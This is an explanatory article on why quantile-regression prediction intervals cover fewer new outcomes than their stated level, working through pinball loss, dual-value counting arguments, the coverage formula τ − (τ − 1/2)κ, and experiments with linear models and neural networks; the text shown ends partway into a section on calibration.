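# Why prediction intervals fitted with quantile loss cover too little, and when covering more than the stated level is worth it

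## Quantile loss, prediction intervals and coverage

A prediction interval is a range that should contain a future outcome with a stated probability. A 90% interval for tomorrow's peak wind speed, for example, might run from 4 to 15 metres per second. If a forecaster issues a 90% interval every morning, the day's peak should fall inside it on roughly nine days in ten. Prediction intervals matter when someone has to prepare for more than the best guess, such as a wind farm operator or a doctor estimating how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure.

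Traditional prediction intervals start from a forecast of the average outcome and add a margin on each side, usually assuming that the errors follow a bell curve of constant width. Quantile regression fits the two ends of the interval directly, without that assumption, so the intervals can be lopsided and can widen on days that are hard to forecast. A well-known problem is that, on new data, these intervals often contain the outcome less frequently than they should. Widening them fixes this but makes them less useful to the person who has to act on them, so how much width is worth adding depends on how serious a miss would be.

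### From quantiles to an interval

The τ-quantile of a quantity is the value that it falls at or below with probability τ, and τ is the quantile level. For daily peak wind, half of all days are at or below the 0.5-quantile, which is the median, and 95% are at or below the 0.95-quantile. A conditional quantile is the quantile among cases with given features x, such as the season and this morning's air pressure. Formally, q_τ(x) is the smallest value y for which P(Y ≤ y | X = x) ≥ τ.

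Two conditional quantiles can serve as the ends of a prediction interval. If 5% of outcomes fall below q_0.05(x) and 5% fall above q_0.95(x), the remaining 90% lie between them. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, describe the obvious method as fitting one function at the 5% level and another at the 95% level, then reporting the range between them. Leaving equal shares of outcomes below and above the interval is a convention. The 2% and 92% quantiles also enclose 90% of outcomes, and may give a narrower interval when the distribution is skewed.

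### The quantile loss

Nobody observes a conditional quantile, so the forecaster needs a way of fitting one from outcomes alone. The quantile loss, also called the pinball loss, does this by charging different prices for the two directions of error. For an outcome y and a forecast a, the loss is

τ · (y − a) if y is above a,

(1 − τ) · (a − y) if y is at or below a.

At τ = 0.95, the loss is 0.95 for a forecast one unit too low and 0.05 for a forecast one unit too high. Because the penalty for being too low is nineteen times as large, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is high enough that outcomes rarely exceed it. At τ = 0.5, the two penalties are equal and the loss is half the absolute error.

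A short calculation shows that the push stops in exactly the right place. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, sets it out as follows. Let F(a) be the probability that the outcome falls at or below a, and suppose that F has no jumps. Raising the forecast by a tiny amount saves τ per unit whenever the outcome lies above, which happens with probability 1 − F(a). It adds 1 − τ per unit whenever the outcome lies below, which happens with probability F(a). The derivative of the expected loss is therefore

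(1 − τ) · F(a) − τ · (1 − F(a)) = F(a) − τ.

The derivative is zero when F(a) = τ, which is the definition of the τ-quantile. Since F never decreases, the derivative is negative to the left of that point and positive to the right, so it is a minimum.

To check the result by hand, suppose the peak winds on six days were 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and 20 metres per second, and let τ = 0.75. Each unit of shortfall then adds 0.75 to the loss, and each unit of excess adds 0.25.

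| Forecast | Charge for outcomes above it | Charge for outcomes below it | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19.50 | 1.25 | 20.75 |
| 7 | 12.75 | 3.50 | 16.25 |
| 10 | 8.25 | 6.50 | 14.75 |
| 11 | 6.75 | 7.50 | 14.25 |
| 12 | 6.00 | 8.75 | 14.75 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 18.75 | 18.75 |

The minimum is at 11, the smallest of the six values with at least 75% of the data at or below it. Replacing the 20 with 200 would raise every total but leave the minimum at 11, because the slope of the total loss depends only on how many outcomes lie on each side of the forecast. At τ = 0.5, every forecast from 4 to 7 has the same total loss, and the usual convention is to take the smallest.

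When the forecast depends on features x, the forecaster replaces the single number a with a function of x, such as a straight line or a neural network, and adjusts the function's coefficients to minimize the total loss over the training examples. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that almost any model trained on squared error can produce quantiles if it is trained on the quantile loss instead.

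Koenker traces median regression, which fits lines by absolute error, to Boscovich in the eighteenth century. He traces the asymmetric version of the loss, for a single quantity without features, back at least to Edgeworth in 1888. *Regression Quantiles* (Koenker and Bassett, 1978) extended the method to regression at any quantile level and derived how the fitted coefficients vary around their true values in large samples.

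### Stated level and test coverage

The stated level c is the share of outcomes that an interval is meant to contain. For the range between the 5% and 95% quantiles, c is 90%. Single bounds also have a stated level. An upper bound fitted at quantile level 0.95 should have 95% of outcomes at or below it, and a lower bound fitted at 0.05 should have 95% of outcomes above it. Test coverage is the share that the interval or bound actually contains, measured on new outcomes not used in the fitting. Under-coverage means test coverage is below the stated level, and over-coverage means it is above.

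Under-coverage is easy to misread for lower bounds, because it means that more outcomes than planned fall below the fitted quantile. If 8% of new outcomes fall below a fitted 5% quantile, the bound is too high and covers 92% of outcomes instead of 95%. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025) define the terms the same way in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, so under-coverage always means that outcomes fall on the wrong side of the bound too often.

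If the two fitted curves do not cross, an outcome cannot be both below the lower end of an interval and above the upper end, so the miss rates on the two sides add up. Two 95% bounds that each cover only 93% make an interval that covers 86%, four points short of its stated 90%. Errors on the two sides can also cancel, so that an interval with 2% of outcomes below it and 8% above it still covers 90%. Both ends are badly placed, since each should have 5% of outcomes beyond it, and this matters a good deal to someone who is concerned only about high winds.

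Coverage measured on a test set is a noisy estimate of true coverage. If true coverage is 90% and the test outcomes are independent, the estimate has a standard error of three percentage points with 100 outcomes and about 0.7 points with 2,000, so a measured 87% over 100 days is only weak evidence that the intervals cover too little. True coverage also varies between fitted models, because each training set gives slightly different coefficients. The claim that quantile regression under-covers is normally about the typical fit, and some individual fits will cover more than the stated level.

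Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, describe an upper bound that covers too much as overly conservative but typically tolerable, and one that covers too little as a failure. Most of the field talks this way, but it is a judgement about which error does more harm, and it will not suit every user. Over-coverage is also different from a high stated level. A 90% interval that contains 99% of outcomes may be just as wide as an accurate 99% interval, but anyone who takes the 90% label at face value will overestimate the chance of a miss tenfold.

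### Average coverage and coverage case by case

Test coverage as defined so far is an average over all cases, so it can hide low coverage in some of them. Suppose a forecaster issues 90% intervals for peak wind on 350 days, of which 250 are calm and 100 are stormy. The intervals contain the peak wind on 245 of the calm days (98%) but on only 70 of the stormy days (70%). Overall coverage is 315 days out of 350, exactly 90%, even though the intervals cover too little on stormy days, when the forecast matters most.

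Statisticians call the average figure marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is stricter, requiring the level to hold for each value of the features. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain the difference with a doctor who tells each patient what range of improvement to expect. The doctor's ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, if they were right often enough for older patients. The same problem arises in forecasting over time when the spread of the errors changes. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most of the literature tested only average coverage, tacitly assuming a constant spread even where it plainly varied.

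Intervals between the true conditional quantiles would, by definition, contain 90% of outcomes at every x, which is a large part of the appeal of fitting quantiles. Fitted quantiles don't guarantee this, and no general-purpose method can do so with intervals of useful length. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier result that any procedure guaranteeing conditional coverage whatever the distribution of the data must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every value of a continuous feature. This is because, without assuming some smoothness, we can't rule out from the data that outcomes behave differently at exactly that value.

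They then tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to meet it is to widen the interval until its average coverage is 99.5%. The interval then misses 0.5% of all cases, and even if every miss fell in one group of that size, the group would still have 95% coverage. For normally distributed errors, going from 95% to 99.5% makes an interval 43% wider. Their main theorem shows that no method valid for all distributions and all such groups can do substantially better than this kind of crude solution. In practice, forecasters settle for checking coverage in a few groups they care about, such as stormy days, and using models whose features can distinguish those groups.

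### Sharpness

Coverage is also a weak measure because useless intervals can achieve it. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook on methods that use spare data to guarantee coverage, state the usual requirement as a probability of at least c. A range from minus infinity to plus infinity always satisfies this. Requiring exactly c does not help much. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a "Trivial Predictor" that ignores the data and alternates between infinite and empty sets in fixed proportion. For a 90% level, it would issue nine infinite ranges for every empty one, and its coverage would be exactly 90% at the end of each cycle.

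Coverage does not measure sharpness, which is how narrow the intervals are. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed that forecasts should be as sharp as possible subject to calibration, meaning that the stated probabilities have to agree with what happens. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a centre that changed each time. An ideal forecaster knew the centre each time. A "climatological" forecaster knew only the long-run spread of outcomes and always issued the same forecast. Their 90% intervals had nearly the same coverage, 90.0% for the ideal forecaster and 90.7% for the climatological one, but the average widths were 3.29 and 4.65.

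The climatological forecaster's average coverage also differs from its coverage in individual cases. Its interval always runs from about −2.33 to 2.33, which contains the outcome 98% of the time when the centre is at 0 but 63% of the time when the centre is at 2.

Comparisons on real data are seldom this clear. Gneiting and colleagues also compared three methods on 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind energy site on the border of Oregon and Washington. One, a standard time-series model, produced 90% intervals with 90.4% coverage and an average width of 6.55 metres per second. Another, which also used readings from nearby weather towers, had 88.4% coverage and an average width of 5.31 metres per second. Its intervals were about a fifth narrower, but their coverage was two percentage points lower. Choosing between the two methods requires a rule for weighing width against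 coverage, such as the interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width.

### Consistency and finite samples

The evidence so far suggests that fitted quantiles should meet their stated level, because the expected loss is smallest at the true quantile. On the training data, the level holds almost automatically. Koenker shows that for a linear fit with an intercept, n examples and d coefficients, τ must lie between N/n and (N + d)/n, where N is the number of examples strictly below the fitted surface. Up to d other examples lie exactly on the surface, so the share at or below it cannot be less than τ.

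As the sample grows and the number of coefficients stays fixed, the test coverage of quantile regression converges to τ. This holds for average coverage even if the linear model is wrong. Changing the intercept shifts every forecast by the same amount, so the derivative worked out above applies to the whole population, and at the minimum the overall share of outcomes at or below the fit must equal τ. A wrong model will still cover too much on calm days and too little on stormy days, or the reverse.

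Yet at ordinary sample sizes, fitted quantiles tend to miss their level, mostly by covering too little. Romano and colleagues found that intervals from neural networks can under-cover substantially, although quantile forests often cover too much. Simple models can under-cover too. Gibbs and colleagues simulated data from a linear model and fitted the correct linear form to 300 examples at quantile level 0.9. Coverage was on target with one feature but visibly too low with fifteen, even though there were still nearly twenty examples per coefficient.

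## How estimating a quantile from limited data lowers its coverage

A linear fit under-covers because its coefficients adapt to the outcomes in the training set but not to new ones. For a bound fitted at a quantile level τ above one half, coverage falls short of τ by about (τ − 1/2)κ, where κ = d/n is the number of fitted coefficients divided by the number of training examples. A 90% bound with one coefficient for every ten examples therefore covers about 86% of new outcomes. A quick count of training points gives this number, and so does a separate argument from the shape of the outcome distribution, which also shows which cases lose coverage.

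### Counting the points on the fit

Suppose we fit a linear model with 20 coefficients, including the intercept, to 200 training examples with τ = 0.9. The fitted surface passes exactly through 20 of the training points. A straight line, which has two coefficients, shows why. As the line slides up or down without touching a data point, the total loss changes at a constant rate, so we can always slide it in a direction that doesn't raise the loss until it touches a point. We can then pivot it about that point, again without raising the loss, until it touches a second point, which fixes the line. Each additional coefficient lets the surface pass through one more point.

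Of the other 180 points, about 170 lie below the surface and 10 above it. So 85% of all the points are strictly below the surface and 95% are on or below it, and the intended 90% lies between these shares, as it always does on training data. But the 20 points on the surface are there because the fit adjusted to them, so their position is poor evidence about new outcomes.

Leave-one-out coverage removes this advantage. It is the share of training points covered when each is predicted by a model fitted to all the others. In this example, all 170 points below the original fit remain covered when left out, and all 10 above it remain uncovered. Of the 20 on the fit, only about 2 remain covered. For the other 18, the fit drops below the point when that point is left out. Leave-one-out coverage is therefore about 172 out of 200, or 86%.

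Leave-one-out coverage estimates test coverage, because each omitted point is new to the model fitted without it. With 200 examples, the average leave-one-out coverage over training sets equals the average test coverage of a model fitted to 199.

### Where the counts come from

The counts follow from the dual values of the training points. A point's dual value is the rate at which the minimum total loss changes as that point's outcome rises and the model is refitted. For a point above the fit, the rate is τ, here 0.9, because each unit the outcome moves away from the fit adds 0.9 to the loss. For a point below the fit, it is −(1 − τ), here −0.1, because each unit the outcome moves toward the fit takes 0.1 off the loss. For a point on the fit, it can be anything from −0.1 to 0.9.

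The dual values must add up to zero, because raising every outcome by one unit would raise the intercept by one unit and leave the total loss unchanged. If the dual values of the 20 points on the fit are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.9, they average 0.4 and add up to 8. The dual values of the other 180 points must then add up to −8, which requires 170 points below the fit and 10 above it.

| Position of point | Number | Dual value of each | Sum of dual values | Still covered when left out |
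|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the fit | 170 | −0.1 | −17 | 170 |
| On the fit | 20 | −0.1 to 0.9 | 8 | about 2 |
| Above the fit | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | | 0 | about 172 |

The last column uses the sign of each point's dual value to tell whether the model would cover that point if it were left out. Gibbs and colleagues proved in November 2025 that a negative value means the outcome lies below its leave-one-out fit and is covered, while a positive value means it lies above and is missed.

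To see why, suppose we fit the model without one point, then add that point back with its outcome exactly on the new fit. The point adds no loss there, so the fit doesn't change and the point's dual value is zero. A point's dual value never falls as its outcome rises, so it is zero or less when the outcome is below the leave-one-out fit and zero or more when the outcome is above it. If the dual values of the points on the fit are spread evenly from −0.1 to 0.9, a tenth of them are negative, or 2 out of 20.

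The same steps work for any n, d and τ. About τn − d/2 points lie below the fit and (1 − τ)n − d/2 above it. Of the d points on it, (1 − τ)d stay covered when left out. Adding up the covered points and dividing by n gives

coverage ≈ τ − (τ − 1/2)κ.

When a training point's dual value is exactly zero, it is unclear whether a fit without that point would cover it. Gibbs and colleagues give the example of the median of three numbers. The fit is the middle number, whose dual value is zero. Without it, any value between the other two is a valid median, so whether the middle number is covered depends on which value the software returns. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the features, or a tiny penalty on the size of the coefficients, removes such ties. They skipped these precautions in their experiments on real data, and the estimates were still accurate. They also proved that, with normally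 distributed features and a linear truth, the share of training points whose dual value is zero or negative converges to the coverage of the fit on new data.

### How even is the spread?

The counts depend on the dual values being evenly spread, which is a heuristic. The best support for it is a relationship between a point's dual value and its leave-one-out residual, which is the point's outcome minus the prediction from a fit that excludes it. *Characterizing the Training-Conditional Coverage of Full Conformal Inference in High Dimensions* (2025) derives this relationship informally for quantile regression with many features and checks it by simulation. Gibbs and colleagues later proved that the dual values have a limiting distribution of the same form, again assuming that the features are normally distributed and the true relationship is linear.

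A point with a large positive residual stays above the fit even when the fit includes it, and its dual value is τ, while a point with a large negative residual stays below and has dual value −(1 − τ). If the residual is small enough, the fit moves to pass through the point, and over this range of residuals the dual value rises linearly from −(1 − τ) to τ. The dual values of points on the fit therefore have a distribution of the same shape as that of the residuals in this range. When κ is small, the range is narrow, so the density of outcomes hardly changes across it and the dual values are spread nearly evenly.

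At κ = 0.1 the window is wide enough for the noise density to vary across it. For normal noise at τ = 0.9, the density is about twice as high at the bottom of the window as at the top, so low dual values are more common than the heuristic assumes. Solving the limiting equations numerically gives about 169 points below the fit, 20 on it and 11 above. Between 2 and 3 of the 20 stay covered when left out. These differences from the heuristic nearly cancel, so coverage is 85.7% instead of 86%.

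### A fit with only an intercept

With no features, we can calculate the expected coverage exactly. The fitted τ-quantile of n numbers is the k-th smallest of them, where k is nτ rounded up to a whole number. The n training values divide the number line into n + 1 gaps, and a new value from the same source is equally likely to fall into any of them. There are k gaps below the k-th smallest value, so the expected coverage is k/(n + 1) for any continuous distribution.

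With 15 training values and τ = 0.9, the bound is the 14th smallest and its coverage is 14/16, or 87.5%. With 19 values it is the 18th smallest, and its coverage is exactly 90%. The difference is due to rounding. On average, rounding up adds a half to nτ, which makes the coverage

(nτ + 1/2)/(n + 1) = τ − (τ − 1/2)/(n + 1).

This is the counting formula for one coefficient, with n + 1 in place of n. The dual value of the single point on the fit also matches the heuristic's assumption. It depends only on the amount of rounding, and it is spread evenly between −(1 − τ) and τ as the rounding varies.

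Gibbs, Cherian and Candès had already used this simplest case in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023). They showed that a standard conformal correction amounts to a quantile regression with only a constant, fitted to held-out data plus a trial value for the new outcome. This fit treats the new point the same way as the others, unlike ordinary quantile regression, which is fitted without it.

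At n = 200 and τ = 0.9, estimating a single coefficient lowers coverage by 0.2 percentage points on average, far less than the standard deviation of coverage across training sets, which is about 2 points. Estimating twenty coefficients lowers it by twenty times as much, about 4 points, which is twice that standard deviation.

### Errors in the slopes

The counting argument gives the size of the loss but doesn't show which inputs lose coverage. To see which, suppose the noise around a linear trend is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The true 0.9-quantile then lies 1.28 above the trend for every input. Estimated slopes are never exactly right, so the fitted bound is too high for some inputs and too low for others.

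At κ = 0.1, the typical error in the bound is about 0.54. If the bound is 0.54 too high in half of cases and 0.54 too low in the other half, its coverage is 96.6% where it is too high and 77.1% where it is too low, for an average of 86.8%. Although the errors are the same size, raising the bound gains 6.6 points of coverage and lowering it loses 12.9.

The asymmetry arises because outcomes become rarer further from the centre. A strip just above the true upper bound contains fewer outcomes than an equally wide strip just below it, so setting the bound slightly too high adds less coverage than setting it too low by the same amount removes. This is true wherever the density is falling, which for a symmetric distribution with a single peak means everywhere above the median. The cumulative distribution function is concave there. The same reasoning applies to lower bounds, with the directions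 reversed.

The figure of 0.54 comes from the classical formula for the variance of quantile regression coefficients. If the features are independent and have a variance of 1, each slope has a variance of about τ(1 − τ)/(nf²), where f is the density of the noise at its τ-quantile. With d slopes, the mean squared error of the bound is κτ(1 − τ)/f², where κ = d/n. For normal noise at τ = 0.9, f is 0.175, so at κ = 0.1 the mean squared error is 0.29, and its square root is 0.54. The loss of coverage is about half the mean squared error times how steeply the density falls at the bound, which is 3.3 points here.

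Bai and colleagues proved that slope errors lower coverage under fairly broad conditions. They assume that the intercept is known and only the slopes are estimated. They also assume that the inputs are symmetric around zero and the noise is symmetric with a single peak. The spread of the noise may vary with the inputs, as long as it is the same at x and −x. For any τ above 3/4, small slope errors then reduce coverage by at least a constant times their squared size. The proof pairs each input x with −x, where the error in the bound is equal and opposite, and averages the coverage at the two points, as in the example above.

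This result applies to any estimate of the slopes, not only one fitted with quantile loss. A forecaster who estimated the slopes by least squares and knew the correct intercept would also under-cover.

### The theorem for the whole fit

In practice the intercept is also unknown, and the main theorem of Bai and colleagues covers the complete fit. Its assumptions are that

- the inputs are normally distributed, with or without correlations between them,
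- the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus noise that is independent of them,
- the noise has a smooth density that is positive at the quantile of interest,
- the number of examples n and the number of features d both grow without limit, while d/n approaches a small constant κ.

Under these conditions, the coverage of a bound fitted at a level τ between 0.5 and 1 converges to a limit below τ. For small κ, the gap is approximately (τ − 1/2)κ, which is again 4 points at τ = 0.9 and κ = 0.1. Bai and colleagues count only the features in d, not the intercept, which makes a difference of 0.2 points when n is 200.

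Classical theory doesn't show this effect because it holds d fixed while n grows, so κ goes to zero. It shows only that coverage varies around τ by an amount of order 1/√n, not whether coverage tends to be too high or too low. More data narrows the gap only if d grows more slowly than n. When the two grow in proportion, the random variation in coverage still shrinks but the gap remains. With 20,000 examples and 2,000 coefficients, nearly every fit at τ = 0.9 would cover close to 86%.

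Normal inputs make the problem tractable because they reduce the fit to two numbers, the overall size of the slope errors and the intercept. As n and d grow, both settle down to fixed values that solve a small system of equations. The equations give the split between the two sources of error. Writing f′ for the slope of the density at the quantile, which is negative when the density is falling, the changes in coverage for small κ are

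from the slopes: (1/2) · f′ · τ(1 − τ)/f² · κ,

from the intercept: −(1/2) · f′ · τ(1 − τ)/f² · κ − (τ − 1/2)κ.

Adding the two lines cancels the terms containing f and f′ and leaves −(τ − 1/2)κ, so the theorem holds for almost any noise distribution. The split between slopes and intercept still depends heavily on the distribution. The table below applies the formulas to three kinds of noise at τ = 0.9 and κ = 0.1.

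| Noise | Change from slopes (points) | Change from intercept (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −3.3 | −0.7 | −4.0 |
| Double exponential | −4.5 | +0.5 | −4.0 |
| Density flat near the quantile | 0.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |

The intercept can therefore push coverage either way. Bai and colleagues proved that it always lowers coverage when the noise is normal, and that for any τ above one half, it raises coverage for some noise distribution. Double exponential noise, which has heavier tails than normal noise, is one example. Bai and colleagues conclude that slope error is the main source of under-coverage, which is true for normal noise but, as the last row shows, not in general.

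To understand the cancellation, suppose a forecaster estimates the slopes on one dataset and then sets the intercept on a second, very large one. The slopes would still be wrong, but the forecaster would raise the intercept until overall coverage was back to 90%. For small errors, this rise is exactly the first term in the intercept's formula. When the same data determine both slopes and intercept, the formula still includes this rise, but the slopes have already adapted to the training outcomes, so the training residuals make the bound look better than it is. The intercept therefore ends up too low, which reduces coverage by (τ − 1/2)κ. Counting gives this quantity directly, without using the shape of the noise.

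Moving the bound up or down by the same amount everywhere to restore average coverage would not correct the slopes. In the example with errors of 0.54, the bound covers far more outcomes for some inputs than for others, and much of that difference would remain.

### Both ends of an interval

The two bounds of a 90% interval each lose about 0.45κ, which makes 0.9κ in total. At κ = 0.1 this is 9 points, so the interval covers about 81% of new outcomes and misses nearly twice as many as it should. For any stated level c with equal tails, the approximation is

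coverage ≈ c(1 − κ).

An interval loses more percentage points of coverage than a single bound with the same stated level. At κ = 0.1, a 90% upper bound covers about 86%, and a 90% interval covers about 81%. Bai and colleagues proved their theorem for single bounds and said they expected similar results for intervals.

The 81% figure is slightly too high. With τ = 0.95 and κ = 0.1, the even-spread heuristic leaves (1 − τ)n − d/2 = 0 training points above the upper bound, which is the limit of where it applies. Solving the full equations for normal noise gives coverage of about 89.6% for each bound and about 79% for the interval.

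Bai and colleagues considered a linear model with many more features than examples, fitted by gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients in small steps that reduce the loss. For symmetric noise, the fit ends at a surface that passes through every training point and is the same for every τ, so a bound meant to cover 95% of outcomes covers about 50%. The two ends of an interval would coincide, leaving it with no width, and it would contain almost no outcomes.

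### Simulations

Bai and colleagues tested their theorem on simulated data with 100 features and normal noise. They varied κ from 0.02 to 0.5 (5,000 training examples down to 200) and τ from 0.5 to 0.98. For each combination, they generated eight datasets and calculated each fit's coverage exactly from the known distribution. The fits consistently under-covered, and their coverage agreed very closely with the full equations, although the theorem strictly applies only as d goes to infinity.

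The simpler formula τ − (τ − 1/2)κ was accurate for almost all values of κ at τ = 0.8, but only for small κ at τ = 0.9 and 0.95. The counting argument explains this pattern. The expected number of points above the fit, (1 − τ)n − d/2, reaches zero at κ = 2(1 − τ), which is 0.4 for τ = 0.8, 0.2 for τ = 0.9, and 0.1 for τ = 0.95. The formula starts to become less accurate before κ reaches this value, and beyond it the dual values can't be evenly spread.

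Gibbs and colleagues ran each setting of their simulation 100 times, with 300 training examples per run. The gap they saw with 15 features was larger with 30, where the formula predicts 14% misses instead of the intended 10%. With 90 features, the fits missed more than twice as many outcomes as intended; the formula predicts 22% misses and the full equations about 24%. Even in that setting, the model had exactly the right form and more than three training examples per coefficient.

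### Linear fits to real data

Real data may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Bai and colleagues fitted linear bounds to six public datasets, using 80% of each for training and averaging over eight random splits. Five of the datasets had at least 44 training examples per feature, so the formula predicts that coverage will fall short by about one point or less, and measured coverage was within about one point of the stated level. The sixth, on crime rates in US communities, had 100 features and 1,599 training examples, so κ was about 1/16. Its coverage was 78.3% at a stated level of 80%, 88.6% at 90%, and 93.8% at 95%.

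The formula predicts coverage of 78.1%, 87.5% and 92.2%. It is almost exact at 80%, but at 95% the measured loss of coverage is less than half the predicted loss. The measured loss also decreases as the level rises, although the formula predicts an increase. Results varied by one to two points between splits, so this pattern is only suggestive.

Bai and colleagues ran a more direct test on a US medical expenditure survey with 139 features. They kept all the features and reduced the number of training examples from about 14,000 to 278, which raised κ from 0.01 to 0.5. They also replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones, generated from a linear model with normal noise, to remove any effect of using the wrong model. The table compares coverage at τ = 0.9 with the value given by the formula.

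| κ | Formula (%) | Real outcomes (%) | Artificial outcomes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 90.1 |
| 0.02 | 89.2 | 89.9 | 90.0 |
| 0.05 | 88.0 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| 0.1 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 88.9 |
| 0.2 | 82.0 | 87.2 | 87.0 |
| 0.5 | 70.0 | 84.8 | 83.7 |

Coverage falls as κ rises, by almost the same amount with real and artificial outcomes. Bai and colleagues took this as evidence that their theory may hold broadly for linear quantile regression on real data. The direction agrees with the theory, but the drop is much smaller than predicted. At κ = 0.1 it is less than a third of the predicted 4 points, and at κ = 0.5 it is about 5 points on real outcomes, while the formula predicts 20. The discrepancy is larger with the full equations, which for normal noise predict coverage of about 81% at κ = 0.2 and 65.5% at κ = 0.5.

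Using the wrong model can't explain the discrepancy, since the artificial outcomes came from a linear model and gave the same result. That leaves the features and the fitting procedure. Survey data usually include many columns recording whether a person belongs to a category. In a small sample, some of these columns may be constant or duplicate each other, so the model has fewer effective coefficients than columns and the true κ is lower than the table suggests. Bai and colleagues also fitted the model by a fixed schedule of small random steps, which may stop short of the exact minimum that both the theorem and the counting argument assume. Stopping early tends to make the model fit its training data less closely. Repeating the test with an exact solver, after removing redundant columns, would show how much of the discrepancy each explains.

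Gibbs and colleagues removed nearly redundant columns in their own tests, which fitted two-sided 90% intervals to data on community crime and on how often people shared news articles online. They trained on 400 examples with up to 99 features for the crime data, and on 200 examples with up to 55 features for the news data. They chose the features at random and repeated each test 20 times. On both datasets, the coverage of ordinary quantile regression fell as the number of features grew, eventually dropping substantially below 90%.

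### What the theory leaves open

No one has proved the formula for inputs that are far from normal. Bai and colleagues believe it also holds when the features are independent and have light tails, because similar results in high-dimensional statistics often carry over from normal inputs to others. Gibbs and colleagues expect the same of their own results. Strongly skewed inputs are harder to handle because the proof about slope errors pairs x with −x, which no longer works, and because a few examples with extreme feature values can strongly influence the fit. For those examples, the window of residuals that the fit can reach is wide, so their dual values may be far from evenly spread.

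No theorem gives how much coverage is lost when the model has the wrong form and d grows in proportion to n. Part of the counting argument still holds, because the link between the sign of a dual value and leave-one-out coverage doesn't require the true relationship to be linear. It requires only independent examples from a common distribution and precautions against ties. But there is no proof of how the dual values are distributed when the model has the wrong form, or when the spread of the noise changes with the inputs.

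A forecaster with a linear model can estimate its coverage on new data without settling these questions. Fitting the model once gives a dual value for each of the n training points, and the share of these values that are zero or negative is the estimate. For a particular dataset, this estimate is more trustworthy than the formula, which is best used before fitting to judge whether a planned model has too many coefficients for the available data. Neither estimate applies directly to neural networks, where the number of coefficients is a poor guide to how closely the model can fit its training data.

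## Neural networks, tree ensembles and other flexible models

Neural networks can under-cover far more than linear fits, while random forests often cover too much. The difference comes mainly from how closely a model follows individual training outcomes, which depends on the kind of model and its training. Flexible models have no formula like the one based on κ, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

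### When the fit passes through every point

Coverage is worst when a model is flexible enough to match every training outcome exactly. As the previous section noted, a linear model with far more features than examples can do this, and Bai and colleagues proved that it then covers about 50% of new outcomes at any quantile level if the noise is symmetric.

Many surfaces pass through all the training points, and gradient descent ends at the one with the smallest coefficients. On a new case, the outcome minus the forecast equals the noise plus the error from the slopes, minus the intercept. Symmetric noise is as likely to be positive as negative, and so is the slope error when the features are normally distributed, so only the intercept can move coverage away from 50%. But the solution with the smallest coefficients spreads the fit over all d slopes, which leaves an intercept of order 1/√d.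 Coverage therefore differs from 50% by an amount that shrinks as d grows. A correct 95% bound would need an intercept well above zero, but the training residuals are all zero and so provide no evidence of this.

### Wide networks and frozen layers

Ordinary networks can get much of the way to this limit. Bai and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on the six datasets they had used for their linear fits, and again averaged the results over eight random splits. They trained every model for 1,500 passes through the data. The table gives the coverage of an upper bound fitted at the 90% level.

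| Dataset | Training examples | Linear (%) | Network, 64 units per layer (%) | Network, 512 units per layer (%) | 512 units, inner layers frozen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community crime | 1,599 | 88.6 | 76.5 | 63.1 | 87.9 |
| Bike rentals | 8,708 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| School achievement | 1,728 | 89.5 | 83.1 | 69.7 | 88.1 |
| Medical spending, panel 19 | 12,628 | 90.1 | 85.5 | 78.6 | 89.0 |
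| Medical spending, panel 20 | 14,032 | 90.1 | 86.5 | 80.8 | 89.6 |
| Medical spending, panel 21 | 12,524 | 90.0 | 83.8 | 73.1 | 89.2 |

The wider network covered less than the narrower one on every dataset. On the crime data, its coverage was 56% at a stated level of 80%, 63% at 90% and 74% at 95%. The 95% bound therefore missed about a quarter of new outcomes, five times as many as it should.

The number of coefficients per training example doesn't predict how much coverage a model loses. The wide network lost 2 points of coverage on the bike data, where it had about 31 coefficients per training example, and 17 points on the third medical panel, where it had about 27.

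In the last column, the inner layers keep their starting values and training adjusts only the output layer. This turns the network into a linear quantile regression on 512 fixed, nonlinear features. It is as wide as before but can't adapt its features to the training outcomes. Its coverage was within about two points of 90% on every dataset, so width and nonlinearity alone reduce coverage very little. Most of the lost coverage comes from training the inner layers. But freezing them also removes more than 99% of the adjustable coefficients, so the experiment can't separate the effect of learning better features from that of simply having more coefficients to adjust.

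Even the frozen networks covered more than the linear theory predicts. On the crime data, with 512 features and 1,599 examples, κ is 0.32. The formula from the previous section then gives 77% coverage, but the measured coverage was 88%. Many of the fixed features probably carry nearly the same information, which would make the effective κ smaller.

### A lower loss with worse calibration

*Beyond Pinball Loss* (Chung, Neiswanger and colleagues, 2021) argues that the quantile loss can mislead a forecaster who uses it to detect this problem. A model is calibrated on a dataset if, at each level τ, a share τ of the outcomes falls at or below its fitted quantile. The paper proves that for any model calibrated on a finite dataset, another model has a lower quantile loss on the same data but worse calibration.

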